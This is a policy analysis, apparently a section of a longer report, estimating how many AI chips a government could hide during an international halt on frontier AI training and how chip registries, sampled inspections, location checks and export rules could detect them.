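A deal at the end of 2025 would have left China with 20,000 to 280,000 hidden H100e, and the deal in the scenario would leave it with ten times as many. The case for an early halt is stronger if the relevant measure is the absolute number of hidden chips, as it would be under a fixed limit on training.

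But the percentages may not hold for earlier dates. The middle estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e, or about 3% of the world stock at the time, and the American authorities do not know where most of them are. That share is more than twice the top of the project's range. The project assumes much better tracking than exists today, and a halt agreed at short notice would start without that tracking. By 2029 the smuggled chips, if they all still worked, would be only 0.33% of the scenario's world stock.

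A government that expects a halt could start diverting chips three years ahead instead of one, and it could also keep any it had already hidden for other reasons. If the 0.1 to 1.4% covers only chips diverted in the final year, earlier stocks would add to it.

### Where the 98.5% figure comes from

The claim that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips comes from Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten, which attributes it to the supplement on covert projects. In his account, inspectors would first find most chips in data centres that are too big and use too much electricity to hide, then trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers.

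The supplement's interval covers how much computing power a cheating China could obtain, whereas 98.5% is the share of the world's chips that inspectors could locate. If China hid 1.4%, the top of the interval, and nobody else hid anything, inspectors would find 98.6%, so Alexander's figure may be that number rounded. At the project's median, they would find 99.25%. Nobody has tested the method behind either estimate by trying to locate a sample of chips. The 98.5% figure is a forecast that depends on the United States and China cooperating, and it should not be used as a measured tracking rate.

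Even when a high percentage of compute is verified, the remainder can also be large. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion quotes an even more demanding figure from the plan, "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified". If that covered all the world's chips in 2029, the remaining 0.1% would be 200,000 H100e.

### Disagreement about the estimate

Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a list of open research questions published the day after the scenario, that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. He thinks further work could easily improve the analysis.

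One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion doubted that either government would cheat. He argued that if there were enough political will for such a deal, both governments would fear advanced AI and neither would want a secret project. He also doubted that anyone else could hide 100,000 GPUs. Another participant replied that two frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain an advantage by secretly going a little above it. The first answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them.

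Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, testified to the US Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across many industries and services, not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). A government with that goal would gain less from secret frontier training. It might still hide chips as insurance against American cheating, even with no plan to use them. The goal could also change once a halt made a lead in AI more valuable. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* is more sceptical about motives in general, and compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside greed and personal interest.

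The danger from a given number of hidden chips depends on what the deal allows everyone else to do. Under the *AI 2040* plan, monitored companies keep adding chips, so a hidden stock of constant size matters less over time. A co-author conceded that 100,000 GPUs would give a secret project little strategic advantage under that plan, but might give it one if the world had stopped AI development and dismantled its chip factories. A halt is closer to the second case, so the absolute numbers in the table matter more than the percentages.

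Another participant expected hidden stocks to shrink over time, because officials change jobs and may disclose what they know, intelligence agencies gather more evidence, and owners may wear their chips out or sell them to a government buy-back programme. This is plausible for chips that companies or local officials hide for profit. A national government could pay people to keep the secret and would have little use for a buy-back, so its stock would probably shrink more slowly.

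### If the United States cheated

No comparable estimate exists for the United States, but the ownership figures suggest that it could hide as many chips much more easily. The five largest American cloud and internet companies owned about 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. To hide 280,000, the top of the project's range for that date, they would have to conceal 2% of their chips. If China had between 2 and 2.8 million H100e, the same number would be 10 to 14% of the national stock, and an inspector would be more likely to notice that they were missing.

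Anthropic, an American AI developer that supports export controls on chips, describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial and wants them to keep it. In a halt, that lead would give China a reason to demand stricter inspections in the United States than in China. China would not accept the same percentage margin of error for both countries, because a 1% error in the American declaration would involve several times as many chips as a 1% error in the Chinese one.

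The records would also give the United States an advantage. Nvidia, Google and Broadcom are subject to American law, so a Chinese inspector would have to trust documents that Washington could order them to alter. Google's TPUs are especially hard to check from outside. A single revision changed Epoch AI's estimate of their computing power by 36%, so a verifier relying on such estimates could not detect a 5% omission. Google has about 5 million H100e, mostly TPUs, so that omission could be as large as 250,000 H100e. The best independent evidence would come from TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the processors for most American accelerators and has records of how many wafers it has sold. Any deal that gave China access to those records would have to overcome the dispute over Taiwan.

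The American government would face other obstacles to hiding chips. Private companies own nearly all of them, and 280,000 H100s would cost about $8 billion at 2024 prices. Listed companies have to account for that much spending, so the government would need executives and auditors to cooperate, or it would have to buy the chips through a classified budget. Journalists and analysts also follow American data centres closely. These obstacles make a large omission riskier but would do less to stop a small one. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion pointed out that both governments could probably assemble more hidden computing power than any private group.

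### China's output of AI chips

Foreign records are weakest for chips made in China. Huawei is the largest Chinese designer, and Epoch AI estimates its 2025 output at about 800,000 Ascend chips, four times the US Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000.

That disagreement alone would let China leave many chips out of its declaration. If Huawei made 800,000 chips, China could declare 200,000 and still match the American government's number. The Ascend 910B has roughly 0.4 times the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic, and the 910C, which combines two of the same processors in one package, has roughly 0.8 times. If three-quarters of the chips were 910Cs and the rest were 910Bs, the average would be 0.7, and the 600,000 undeclared chips would equal 420,000 H100e. That is 2.1% of the world stock at the end of 2025, more than the project's upper limit for a whole year of diversion.

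On the same assumption, Huawei's 2025 output was between 140,000 and 560,000 H100e. Cambricon, the second designer with a usable count, adds about 30,000, for a total of 170,000 to 590,000. The total leaves out several smaller Chinese designers.

The range for 2026 is wider. China's policy of discouraging American chips increased demand for domestic ones, but export controls limited the supply of foreign memory and manufacturing equipment. If output was one to two times its 2025 level, it came to between 170,000 and 1.2 million H100e. On Epoch AI's trend, all designers would sell about 33 million H100e in 2026, so China's factories would contribute 0.5% to 4% of the total.

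A statement from Nvidia supports the upper part of that range. In July 2026 a spokesperson told The Wire China that China had "millions of domestic chips", more than enough for every military use. If Huawei produced Ascends at Epoch AI's figure for 2025 and at twice that rate in 2026, it would have made about 1.6 million between January 2025 and July 2026, and earlier production could bring the total to 2 million. The Commerce Department's figure implies no more than 400,000 for the same months. But Nvidia was defending itself against a report about its Chinese partners, and the statement suited its long-standing argument that export controls achieve little. Nvidia may also have counted small chips of little use for training.

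### Foreign foundries and stored parts

Some "Chinese" chips contain processors made by foreign foundries, which are companies that manufacture chips to other companies' designs. Chinese designers have used shell companies to get past foundries' checks on their customers. TSMC made Ascend processors for one such intermediary until it stopped deliveries in 2024. Published estimates range from about 2 million to 3 million processors. At 0.4 H100e each, they would be enough for finished chips totaling 800,000 to 1.2 million H100e, though Huawei has already used many of the processors.

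A stored processor is easier to hide than a working server because it is only a few centimetres across, draws no power and needs no cooling. A government could keep it in a warehouse until after the first inspections. But a processor cannot train anything until someone has packaged it with high-bandwidth memory, so the scarcer of the two parts limits how many accelerators a stockpile can yield.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in December 2024, which gives a rough upper limit. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight, which works out to about 0.1 H100e per stack, or 700,000 H100e for all 7 million. The next table shows how many stacks would have been left after 2025 if Huawei had received all of them and had no other supply.

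| Huawei's output in 2025 | Stacks used | Stacks left | Finished chips | Chips the remaining memory could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 chips | 1.4 million | 5.6 million | 140,000 H100e | 560,000 H100e |
| 800,000 chips | 5.6 million | 1.4 million | 560,000 H100e | 140,000 H100e |

The two uncertainties offset each other. If the Commerce Department's low figure is right, Huawei had fewer finished chips but more memory in storage, so a verifier who accepted a low declaration of chips would have to ask where the memory went. Memory that reached China before December 2024, or that Chinese companies have made since, would raise both rows of the table, and packaging failures would lower them.

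A government could also store finished chips. They deteriorate little in storage, since most wear comes from use. They lose value mainly because newer models outperform them, and a halt would slow that loss by stopping the open competition that makes old chips obsolete.

### Production after a halt begins

If a halt let factories continue to make AI chips for permitted uses, as it might, a government could hide part of the output by understating the yield, the share of processors on each wafer that work. Suppose a wafer holds 60 processors and the factory reports a yield of 40% when the true figure is 50%. It would declare 24 working processors and keep the other six, a fifth of its real output. Inspectors would not detect this by counting wafers.

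If annual output were 600,000 H100e, a fifth would be 120,000. Across the range for 2026 output, a fifth would be between 34,000 and 240,000 H100e a year. Chinese factories have a low yield on large processors, which makes a low declared yield believable. To show that it was false, inspectors would need the factory's test data or a chance to examine the rejected processors.

A ban on all production of AI chips would make cheating harder but not impossible, because the same factories could keep making phone processors. A hidden output of 120,000 H100e would require 300,000 AI processors, or 10,000 wafers at 30 working processors per wafer. A factory that processes 20,000 wafers a month could make them with about 4% of its annual capacity. The processors would also need 1.2 million stacks of memory, and inspectors might notice missing stacks in the memory maker's records more easily than missing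 wafers in the factory's.

Better equipment could raise these figures. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very fine patterns on wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that former ASML engineers in China had completed a prototype, according to an article from The Economist quoted in the AI Futures Project's discussion. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. A prototype is still far from factory production, but if China meets the target, it could have a small supply of more advanced chips by the time of the scenario's deal in 2029.

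Chip failures would do little to exhaust a state's hidden stock unless inspectors also controlled the factories. A critic in the same discussion believed that GPUs mostly break after about five years, so a secret project would run out of them, but the evidence on failures suggests slower losses. At 5% a year, 500,000 H100e would shrink to about 390,000 after five years and 300,000 after ten, and at 9% to about 310,000 and 190,000. Continued production could also replace failed chips. At the 5% rate, the first year's losses would be 25,000, less than even the low estimate for hidden production.

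### How much domestic output could be missing

Chinese chip designers' combined output for 2025 and 2026 is between 340,000 and 1.8 million H100e. Nobody has data on what share of it a government could leave out of its declaration. Leaving out 10% of the low total would hide 34,000 H100e, and leaving out 30% of the high total would hide about 530,000. The AI Futures Project's percentages, applied to a world stock of 40 million H100e, give nearly the same range, 40,000 to 560,000. This agreement does not confirm either estimate, because the 10% and 30% are guesses.

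Only some of the chips a government held back would add to the count of untracked chips. The smuggling estimate already includes smuggled chips that the Chinese government took over, and the estimate for older hardware already includes A100s in state laboratories. Undeclared domestic chips and legal imports that their owners falsely reported as scrapped would add to the count. Stored parts would add to it only once someone had made them into working accelerators.

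## What a chip registry would capture and what it would miss

After governments agreed to a halt, a registry would be the main way to find out how many chips were missing. The verifier would compare the number of chips manufacturers had made with the number owners declared, then try to explain the difference. The smallest number of hidden chips the verifier could detect would depend mostly on how accurate the records were and how many chips the rules exempted.

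### Building the registry

In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe how governments could locate existing chips. Governments would start with the past few years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. The most useful records for a registry would link each chip's serial number to a server, a buyer and a delivery address.

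Scher and colleagues argue that even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This is likely for imported chips but not for chips made in a government's own factories.

Next, everyone with chips totalling more than 16 H100e would report them to their own government, which would share the reports with foreign inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, but only in monitored facilities. The largest data centres could stay where they are and add monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move their chips into a smaller number of secure sites, and governments could encourage this by offering cheap electricity or buying the chips.

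The appendix sets a target date for bringing clusters of each size under monitoring. It also rates how useful each source of information would be to foreign inspectors. Owners' reports, sales records and whistleblowers get the top rating for every cluster size in the table below, so the last column lists only the other top-rated sources.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target date | Other sources rated very useful |
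|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Inspections, satellite images, power monitoring |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Inspections, satellite images, power monitoring, black-market monitoring |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Inspections, black-market monitoring |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Black-market monitoring |

The target dates roughly follow the time a cluster would need to reach the treaty's training limit, so inspectors would usually arrive before a banned run could finish. The dates fit poorly for clusters just below a size boundary. For example, a cluster of 5,000 H100e could reach the limit in just over two days, but its target date is Day 10.

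Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most chips quickly, because a few very large sites hold most of them. They base this on a curve fitted to data on known AI supercomputers. Such data are probably least complete for small clusters, so the curve is less reliable for estimating how many chips would still be unregistered after Day 100. The treaty text gives owners 120 days to register. The two years in the table are how long authorities might need to find the small clusters whose owners had not registered them.

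The verifier would then match the two sets of records and inspect sites to check the result. After that, owners would have to update the registry whenever they sold, moved or scrapped a chip. Under the MIRI plan, international inspectors would accompany all major transfers. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to certify that they were destroyed and not repaired for use elsewhere. The registry would also have to record repairs, since a supplier that replaces a faulty chip under warranty installs a chip with a new serial number in an old server.

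A registry shows how many chips a site has but not what they are doing. To check that, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which inspectors would use sensors such as power meters to help estimate how much computing a data centre had done, then compare that total with the work its operator declared. The expected total depends on the number of chips, so compute accounting needs an accurate registry.

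Compute accounting could also reveal some errors in the registry. Ten thousand H100s draw at most 7 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. If a site that declared 10,000 H100s used much more power than those chips and their equipment could explain, inspectors would have a reason to recount. But Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power use among the problems researchers still have to solve. If the prediction were uncertain by 10%, inspectors could not tell 10,000 chips from 11,000 from the meter readings.

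### The balance equation

The comparison between manufacturers' and owners' records takes the form of a simple balance:

unaccounted for = made − registered − proven destroyed − in transit

A hypothetical stock of 22 million H100e would include the 20 million that designers had sold by the end of 2025 and an allowance of 2 million for finished chips they had not yet sold. If owners had registered 17.4 million and proved that 200,000 had been destroyed, and another 4 million were in transit, 400,000 H100e would be unaccounted for.

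"In transit" here means sold but not yet installed. At the end of 2025, between 4 and 8 million H100e were in transit. In the example, a 10% error in the figure for chips in transit would be as large as the whole gap. A registry could avoid most of this problem by assigning every chip to a named holder from the day it left the factory.

Even if nobody hid anything, mistakes in the records would make some chips appear to be missing. The next table shows how much computing capacity that would be for a given share of the 22 million H100e, and compares it with the middle estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China.

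| Recording error | Apparent gap | Gap as a share of the smuggling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 million H100e | 167% |
| 1% | 220,000 H100e | 33% |
| 0.1% | 22,000 H100e | 3% |

With an error of 5%, the verifier could not tell smuggling on that scale from poor paperwork. An error of 0.1% would make the smuggling obvious, but in a stock of about 22 million H100e it would still leave 22,000 unaccounted for, and that many H100s running together could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 13 hours. To reduce the gap to 1,000 H100e, the records could wrongly list no more than one chip in 22,000 as missing. At the same error rates, the gaps would be nearly twice as large in a stock of 40 million H100e.

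A serial-number registry lists individual chips instead of estimating their number, so each error concerns one chip, and someone can correct it by checking an invoice or opening a server. An analyst who estimates the number of chips from revenue and an assumed price cannot identify which chips the estimate wrongly includes or omits.

Matching serial numbers also catches mistakes that cancel out in a total. Suppose a manufacturer sold 1,000 chips and owners filed 1,000 registry entries, 20 of them duplicates. The totals would agree, but comparing serial numbers would show that 20 chips had no entry. Epoch AI made a similar mistake in a set of totals when it double-counted Oracle's chips.

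No public audit seems to have checked the accuracy of chip companies' serial records, so nobody has yet shown that the target of 0.1% error is achievable. The equation also depends on an honest figure for chips made. If China supplied records that matched the lowest estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, but the highest estimate was correct, the verifier could find no gap and still be missing more than 400,000 H100e.

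### Innocent gaps and exempt chips

A gap does not prove that anyone is hiding chips, because some buyers will have gone bankrupt, lost their invoices or thrown away dead hardware without asking for a certificate. If 2% of a stock of 22 million H100e failed each year, owners would have to account for 440,000 H100e of dead chips. If they could not prove what had happened to a quarter of these, the gap would grow by 110,000 H100e a year.

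The verifier would learn more from the pattern of missing chips than from the total. Losses from poor paperwork should be scattered among many owners and concentrated in older models. Four thousand missing chips of the same recent model, all sold through one distributor within a few months, would be much more suspicious than 4,000 missing A100s from several hundred universities.

Exempt chips, those in sets of up to 16 H100e, would also create a gap between manufacturers' records and the registry, because only the manufacturers' records include them. Scher and colleagues' timetable lists the target date for a single H100 as "never", which is reasonable for chips considered individually.

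There is no reliable count of the chips in such small sets, but old A100s probably make up a large part of them. If a quarter of the A100s outside the five largest American cloud and internet companies were in exempt sets, they would amount to between 33,000 and 40,000 H100e. The quarter is a guess, but the estimate shows that exempt chips could easily outnumber the mistakes in a registry that was 99.9% accurate.

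If 1% of the 22 million H100e were exempt, the exempt chips would be in at least 13,750 places. Most of the holders would be small companies, laboratories and hospitals with no interest in breaking a treaty. But a military-linked institution that bought a single H100 server would also be exempt, unless it kept the server with other servers.

The threshold mainly exempts older hardware, and fewer new purchases will fall below it each year as chips get faster. A single server with eight B200s counts as 20 H100e and would need registration, whereas two H100 servers would not.

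A lower threshold would reduce the gap, but a threshold of 8 H100e would require an entry for every standard H100 server, and many more university departments would have to admit inspectors. A less burdensome option would be to require a short declaration for exempt chips, listing the serial numbers and the owner's name, without monitoring them. The verifier could then subtract those chips from the gap and investigate the rest.

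### What inspections prove

Inspectors could not visit every small site at once, so they would have to check a sample. If they chose sites at random, the chance that every site in the sample obeyed the rules would be:

chance of a clean sample = (1 − share of sites in breach)^(number of sites inspected)

If 1% of declared sites were in breach and inspectors visited 300, the chance of finding no breach would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding none at 300 sites would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of declared sites were in breach. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 inspections.

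This calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every breach at the sites they visit. If they recognised only 80%, the limit would rise from 1% to about 1.25%. The calculation also assumes that owners have no time to prepare, so inspecting sites on a known schedule would prove much less.

If owners declared 5,000 sites and inspectors found no breaches in a sample of 300, 50 sites (1%) could still be in breach. Those sites could hold more or less than 1% of the chips, depending on their size. Inspectors would therefore visit all the largest sites and sample only the smaller ones. Scher and colleagues' plan sends staff to the major data centres on the first day.

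A larger limitation is that the sample contains only declared sites. Clean inspections of those sites, whether 300 or 3,000, would provide no evidence about undeclared ones. Finding undeclared sites takes other methods, such as intelligence and data on electricity use.

Sampling the manufacturers' records would avoid part of this problem. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could spot-check sales data. If inspectors picked 300 serial numbers at random from the sales records and asked to see each chip, the sample could include chips at undeclared sites, because the manufacturer had recorded their sale. If they found all 300, no more than about 1% of the recorded chips could be missing, or 220,000 H100e if all the chips were equally fast.

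To show that fewer than 22,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to trace every chip in a sample of 3,000. To show that fewer than 1,000 were missing, they would need a sample of about 66,000. They are unlikely to trace every chip, since some will be untraceable for innocent reasons. If they failed to find just one chip in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the missing share would rise from about 1% to 1.6%, or 350,000 H100e. Sampling can therefore show that most chips are where they should be, but it cannot rule out a hidden cluster of a thousand.

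Inspectors at a data centre would need to look for every chip registered there, which would reveal any that had left the building. They would also need to check every chip in the building against the registry to find any that the owner had not declared.

### Location checks and expiring licences

A registry is accurate only as of its last update, but chips could help keep it current by reporting where they are. One method is to time a chip's reply to a message from a server at a known location. The chip signs the reply with a secret key that identifies it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server were in Singapore, that would rule out Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away.

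A slow reply proves little, because it might come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. The method also gives a maximum distance rather than an address. That is often enough for export controls, where the main question is which country a chip is in. In a halt, the verifier would need to know which building the chip is in, so inspectors could use location checks to identify doubtful registry entries but would still need to visit.

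An expiring licence would go further. A lock in the chip would stop it from working after a certain date unless it received a new signed permission. The verifier could then stop a missing chip without finding it, because the holder would have to ask for a renewal. Scher and colleagues describe a version in which several countries would have to approve each renewal, so that they could disable the chips of a country that left the treaty. They mention this as an option but leave it out of their draft.

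The licence period would have to be short. A thousand H100s with 90 days left on their licences could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times the MIRI limit, before they stopped. Keeping a thousand chips below the limit would require licences of no more than 12 days, so millions of chips with permitted uses would need frequent renewals. Baker and colleagues also urge caution about verification tools that can be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

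These methods do much less for chips already sold. A manufacturer has to build a hardware lock into the chip, and current chips do not have one. Location checks could be added through an update to the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. Under the MIRI plan, owners who wanted security or performance updates would also have to accept tracking. But Scher and colleagues point out that updates are voluntary and that the security of current chips would probably not withstand a determined government. They expect firmware tracking to help mainly with private holders and to supplement other evidence.

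If sales continue to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, designers will have sold about 135 million H100e by the end of 2027. A lock requirement that began then would cover none of those chips. If a halt also ended chip production, only a small part of the stock would ever have locks.

Monitoring equipment outside the chip is easier to add later. Baker and colleagues think that existing hardware could be fitted with power sensors and with network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips. These devices would help verify what registered chips are doing, but somebody would first have to find the chips.

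### Tracking law and software in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025, is the closest thing to a tracking requirement before the US Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42 to 0 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026).

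By November, the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, and the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the act's final version. Congress still had to pass the defence act, which it has done every year for half a century.

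The committee's version of the bill requires neither location technology nor a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea, although news reports often describe the bill as a tracking law. ZDNet Korea also reports that the Commerce Department could waive some of the rules to protect American competitiveness. Companies could comply through facility inspections, written assurances or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which of these to demand, so the law could produce anything from a near-continuous record of locations to a file of written assurances from customers.

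*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the committee's text for allowing "periodic" audits, because an owner who can predict an inspection can prepare for it. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is consistent with sampling statistics. Commerce could fix this without a new law by choosing audit dates at random.

The bill also gives the department up to a year to introduce the requirement, according to the amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June. The requirement would then apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would not cover chips inside the United States, older chips abroad that stayed with the same owner, or Chinese-made chips. Since American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, a registry built only on this law would probably omit more chips than it included.

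The export rule of 19 November 2026 is already in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. It is an interim final rule, open for public comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

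The rule's threshold of about 750 H100s for Chinese customers applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres that share their work. Operators that were already above the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days from its effective date to get a licence.

The rule's record-keeping requirements are most relevant to a registry. Exporters have to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can reach chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for restricted customers. These records would help a verifier because they cover users, whom sales records omit. But they would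 be spread across many exporters' files and would not give each chip's location.

Malaysia is moving closer to a system of owners' declarations. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Inspectors could check the imports against Nvidia's shipping records and the power use against the number of chips.

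The main location software in use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a small program that runs on the customer's servers and sends basic data about each GPU and its server to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* says the program is neither a GPS tracker nor a remote switch. Customers use it to show US auditors which GPUs they have and where. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

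The tool covers about 100,000 GPUs, equal to roughly 1.4% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, and an even smaller share of the chips now in use. Making the tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds will raise the share, but TechRadar notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to customers who refuse. Customers with nothing to hide are the most likely to install it promptly. One American reseller with a base in Malaysia told Martin that he would gladly adopt the tool if it helped his customers get approval for GPUs.

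### Objections from industry and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He admitted that Nvidia never put this in writing. Newsroom America relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

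Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can check the location of chips whose owners cooperate, but it is still fair to call the method untested against owners who want to deceive it. The reseller who spoke to Martin complained that the new export rules made customers who had already passed background checks go through another layer of compliance.

Nvidia's strongest objection is that hackers could exploit remote controls. The company said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a serious argument against expiring licences, since anyone who stole the signing keys or found a flaw in the lock might be able to shut down data centres around the world. It is much weaker against a location check that cannot turn a chip off.

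China also objects to tracking. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against adding tracking features or "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities" to its chips, according to Vietnam Star. The American government can disregard this objection when it enforces export controls, since they are meant to keep the chips out of China. But a halt would need China's consent, and China would have little reason to trust location data that passed through an American company's servers. The United States would have the same doubts about Huawei's records.

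Both governments would therefore need equipment they could examine for themselves. Baker and colleagues propose publishing the designs of chips' security features and using monitoring devices that both sides have vetted, but much of this technology has yet to be built or tested. Until it exists, a registry would have to rely mainly on paper records, visits and people willing to report what they know.

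## How much one actor could gather and run

Some of the estimates so far include the same chips. A smuggled A100, for example, is both a diverted chip and an old one, and if the Chinese government took it over and left it out of a declaration, it would also be a withheld chip. The estimates also refer to different dates, so the table lists them separately.

| Component | Date | Range (H100e) | Who holds the chips | From whom they are hidden |
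|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China | End of 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million | Chinese companies, resellers and universities | US export office, perhaps also the Chinese government |
| Working A100s outside the five largest American cloud and internet companies | End of 2026 | 130,000–160,000 | Smaller companies, laboratories and dealers | Mostly nobody, but the records have lapsed |
| A100s in sets too small to register | End of 2026 | 33,000–40,000 | Small companies, laboratories and hospitals | Nobody, but no rule requires a report |
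| Chinese-made chips left out of a declaration | Output of 2025 and 2026 | 34,000–530,000 | Chinese government and companies | Foreign inspectors |
| Chips a cheating China could divert in the year before a deal | World stock of September 2026 | 40,000–560,000 | Secret Chinese state project | Foreign inspectors |
| Undeclared American chips | End of 2025 | No estimate (280,000 would be 2% of the five companies' chips) | American companies or government | Foreign inspectors |

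Nobody has estimated how many chips smugglers divert to countries other than China, or how many gaming cards buyers have collected in bulk, so the table omits both.

### Removing the overlaps

The overlap between smuggled chips and old ones is small. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s. If the rest were A100s, they numbered about 29,000, equal to 9,000 H100e. Even if a third of that year's chips had been A100s, the overlap would be about 18,000 H100e.

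The two estimates of what China might withhold could overlap completely, so a total can include only one of them. One starts from the output of Chinese factories, and the other is a share of the world's computing power that China could obtain from any source, including smugglers. The larger A100 figure already includes the A100s in small sets, so adding them would count them twice.

Adding published estimates together can also count the same chips twice. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power leaves out smuggled chips, but Epoch AI added them to the same database on 30 April 2026, so adding the smuggling estimate to a later version would double count them. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e for China already includes smuggled chips. It also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the host countries would register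 in a halt. The table leaves out the customs gap of about $3 billion that Epoch AI found in Malaysia's trade with China because the gap may consist of servers from the known smuggling cases.

A total for the end of 2026 requires extending the smuggling estimate by a year. If smugglers moved 140,000 to 280,000 chips in 2026 (between half and all of the 2025 number), and all were Blackwells worth 2.5 H100e each, they added 350,000 to 700,000 H100e. Adding the middle of that range to the 660,000 from earlier years gives about 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's interval for 2025 runs from a little under half to about 2.4 times its median. The same proportions would give a range of 0.5 to 2.9 million H100e for the end of 2026.

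Adding the undeclared Chinese-made chips and the A100s outside the five companies brings the total to between 0.7 and 3.6 million H100e. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million, or 3% of a world stock that would exceed 50 million if sales kept growing at the recent rate. Smuggled chips make up about four-fifths of that estimate. The range is probably too wide, because the components are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest values together.

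### Three choices for China

The total depends heavily on what China does when the halt begins.

If China joins and registers everything, including smuggled chips, the total falls to about 120,000 to 150,000 H100e, nearly all old A100s. An unknown number of chips would remain, such as those diverted to other countries. China would have to let owners declare smuggled chips without punishment, and the United States would have to accept the chips staying where they were.

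If China joins but conceals its smuggled and undeclared chips, the untracked stock is the full 0.7 to 3.6 million H100e. A government could not use all of that, because it would first have to find the chips and take them from their owners.

If China stays out of the halt, training on those chips wouldn't break any agreement China has accepted. The verifier still couldn't locate them, but they would be only some of the chips outside the halt. If China has 10% of the world stock, as Epoch AI's import data suggest, a halt in September 2026 would have left out about 4 million H100e, which China could have used openly.

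### From many owners to one

We can infer little about any one owner's holdings from a total of 1.5 million H100e. Even the largest smuggling scheme seems to have supplied many buyers. In the Supermicro indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, prosecutors say the company that bought the servers could not store or use so many and passed most of them on through a network of outside brokers.

Orders in the Chinese market were also small by the standards of frontier AI. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. The $120 million order for 2,400 H100s came from a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. In three such deals on Epoch AI's list, the price was roughly $50,000 per H100, about twice the official price. A business that pays that much is unlikely to leave the chips idle, so most smuggled chips are probably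 already in commercial use. Anyone gathering them for secret training would have to buy them from those businesses, seize them or persuade the owners to take part.

How hard that would be depends on the number needed. The three cases below are illustrations, not forecasts.

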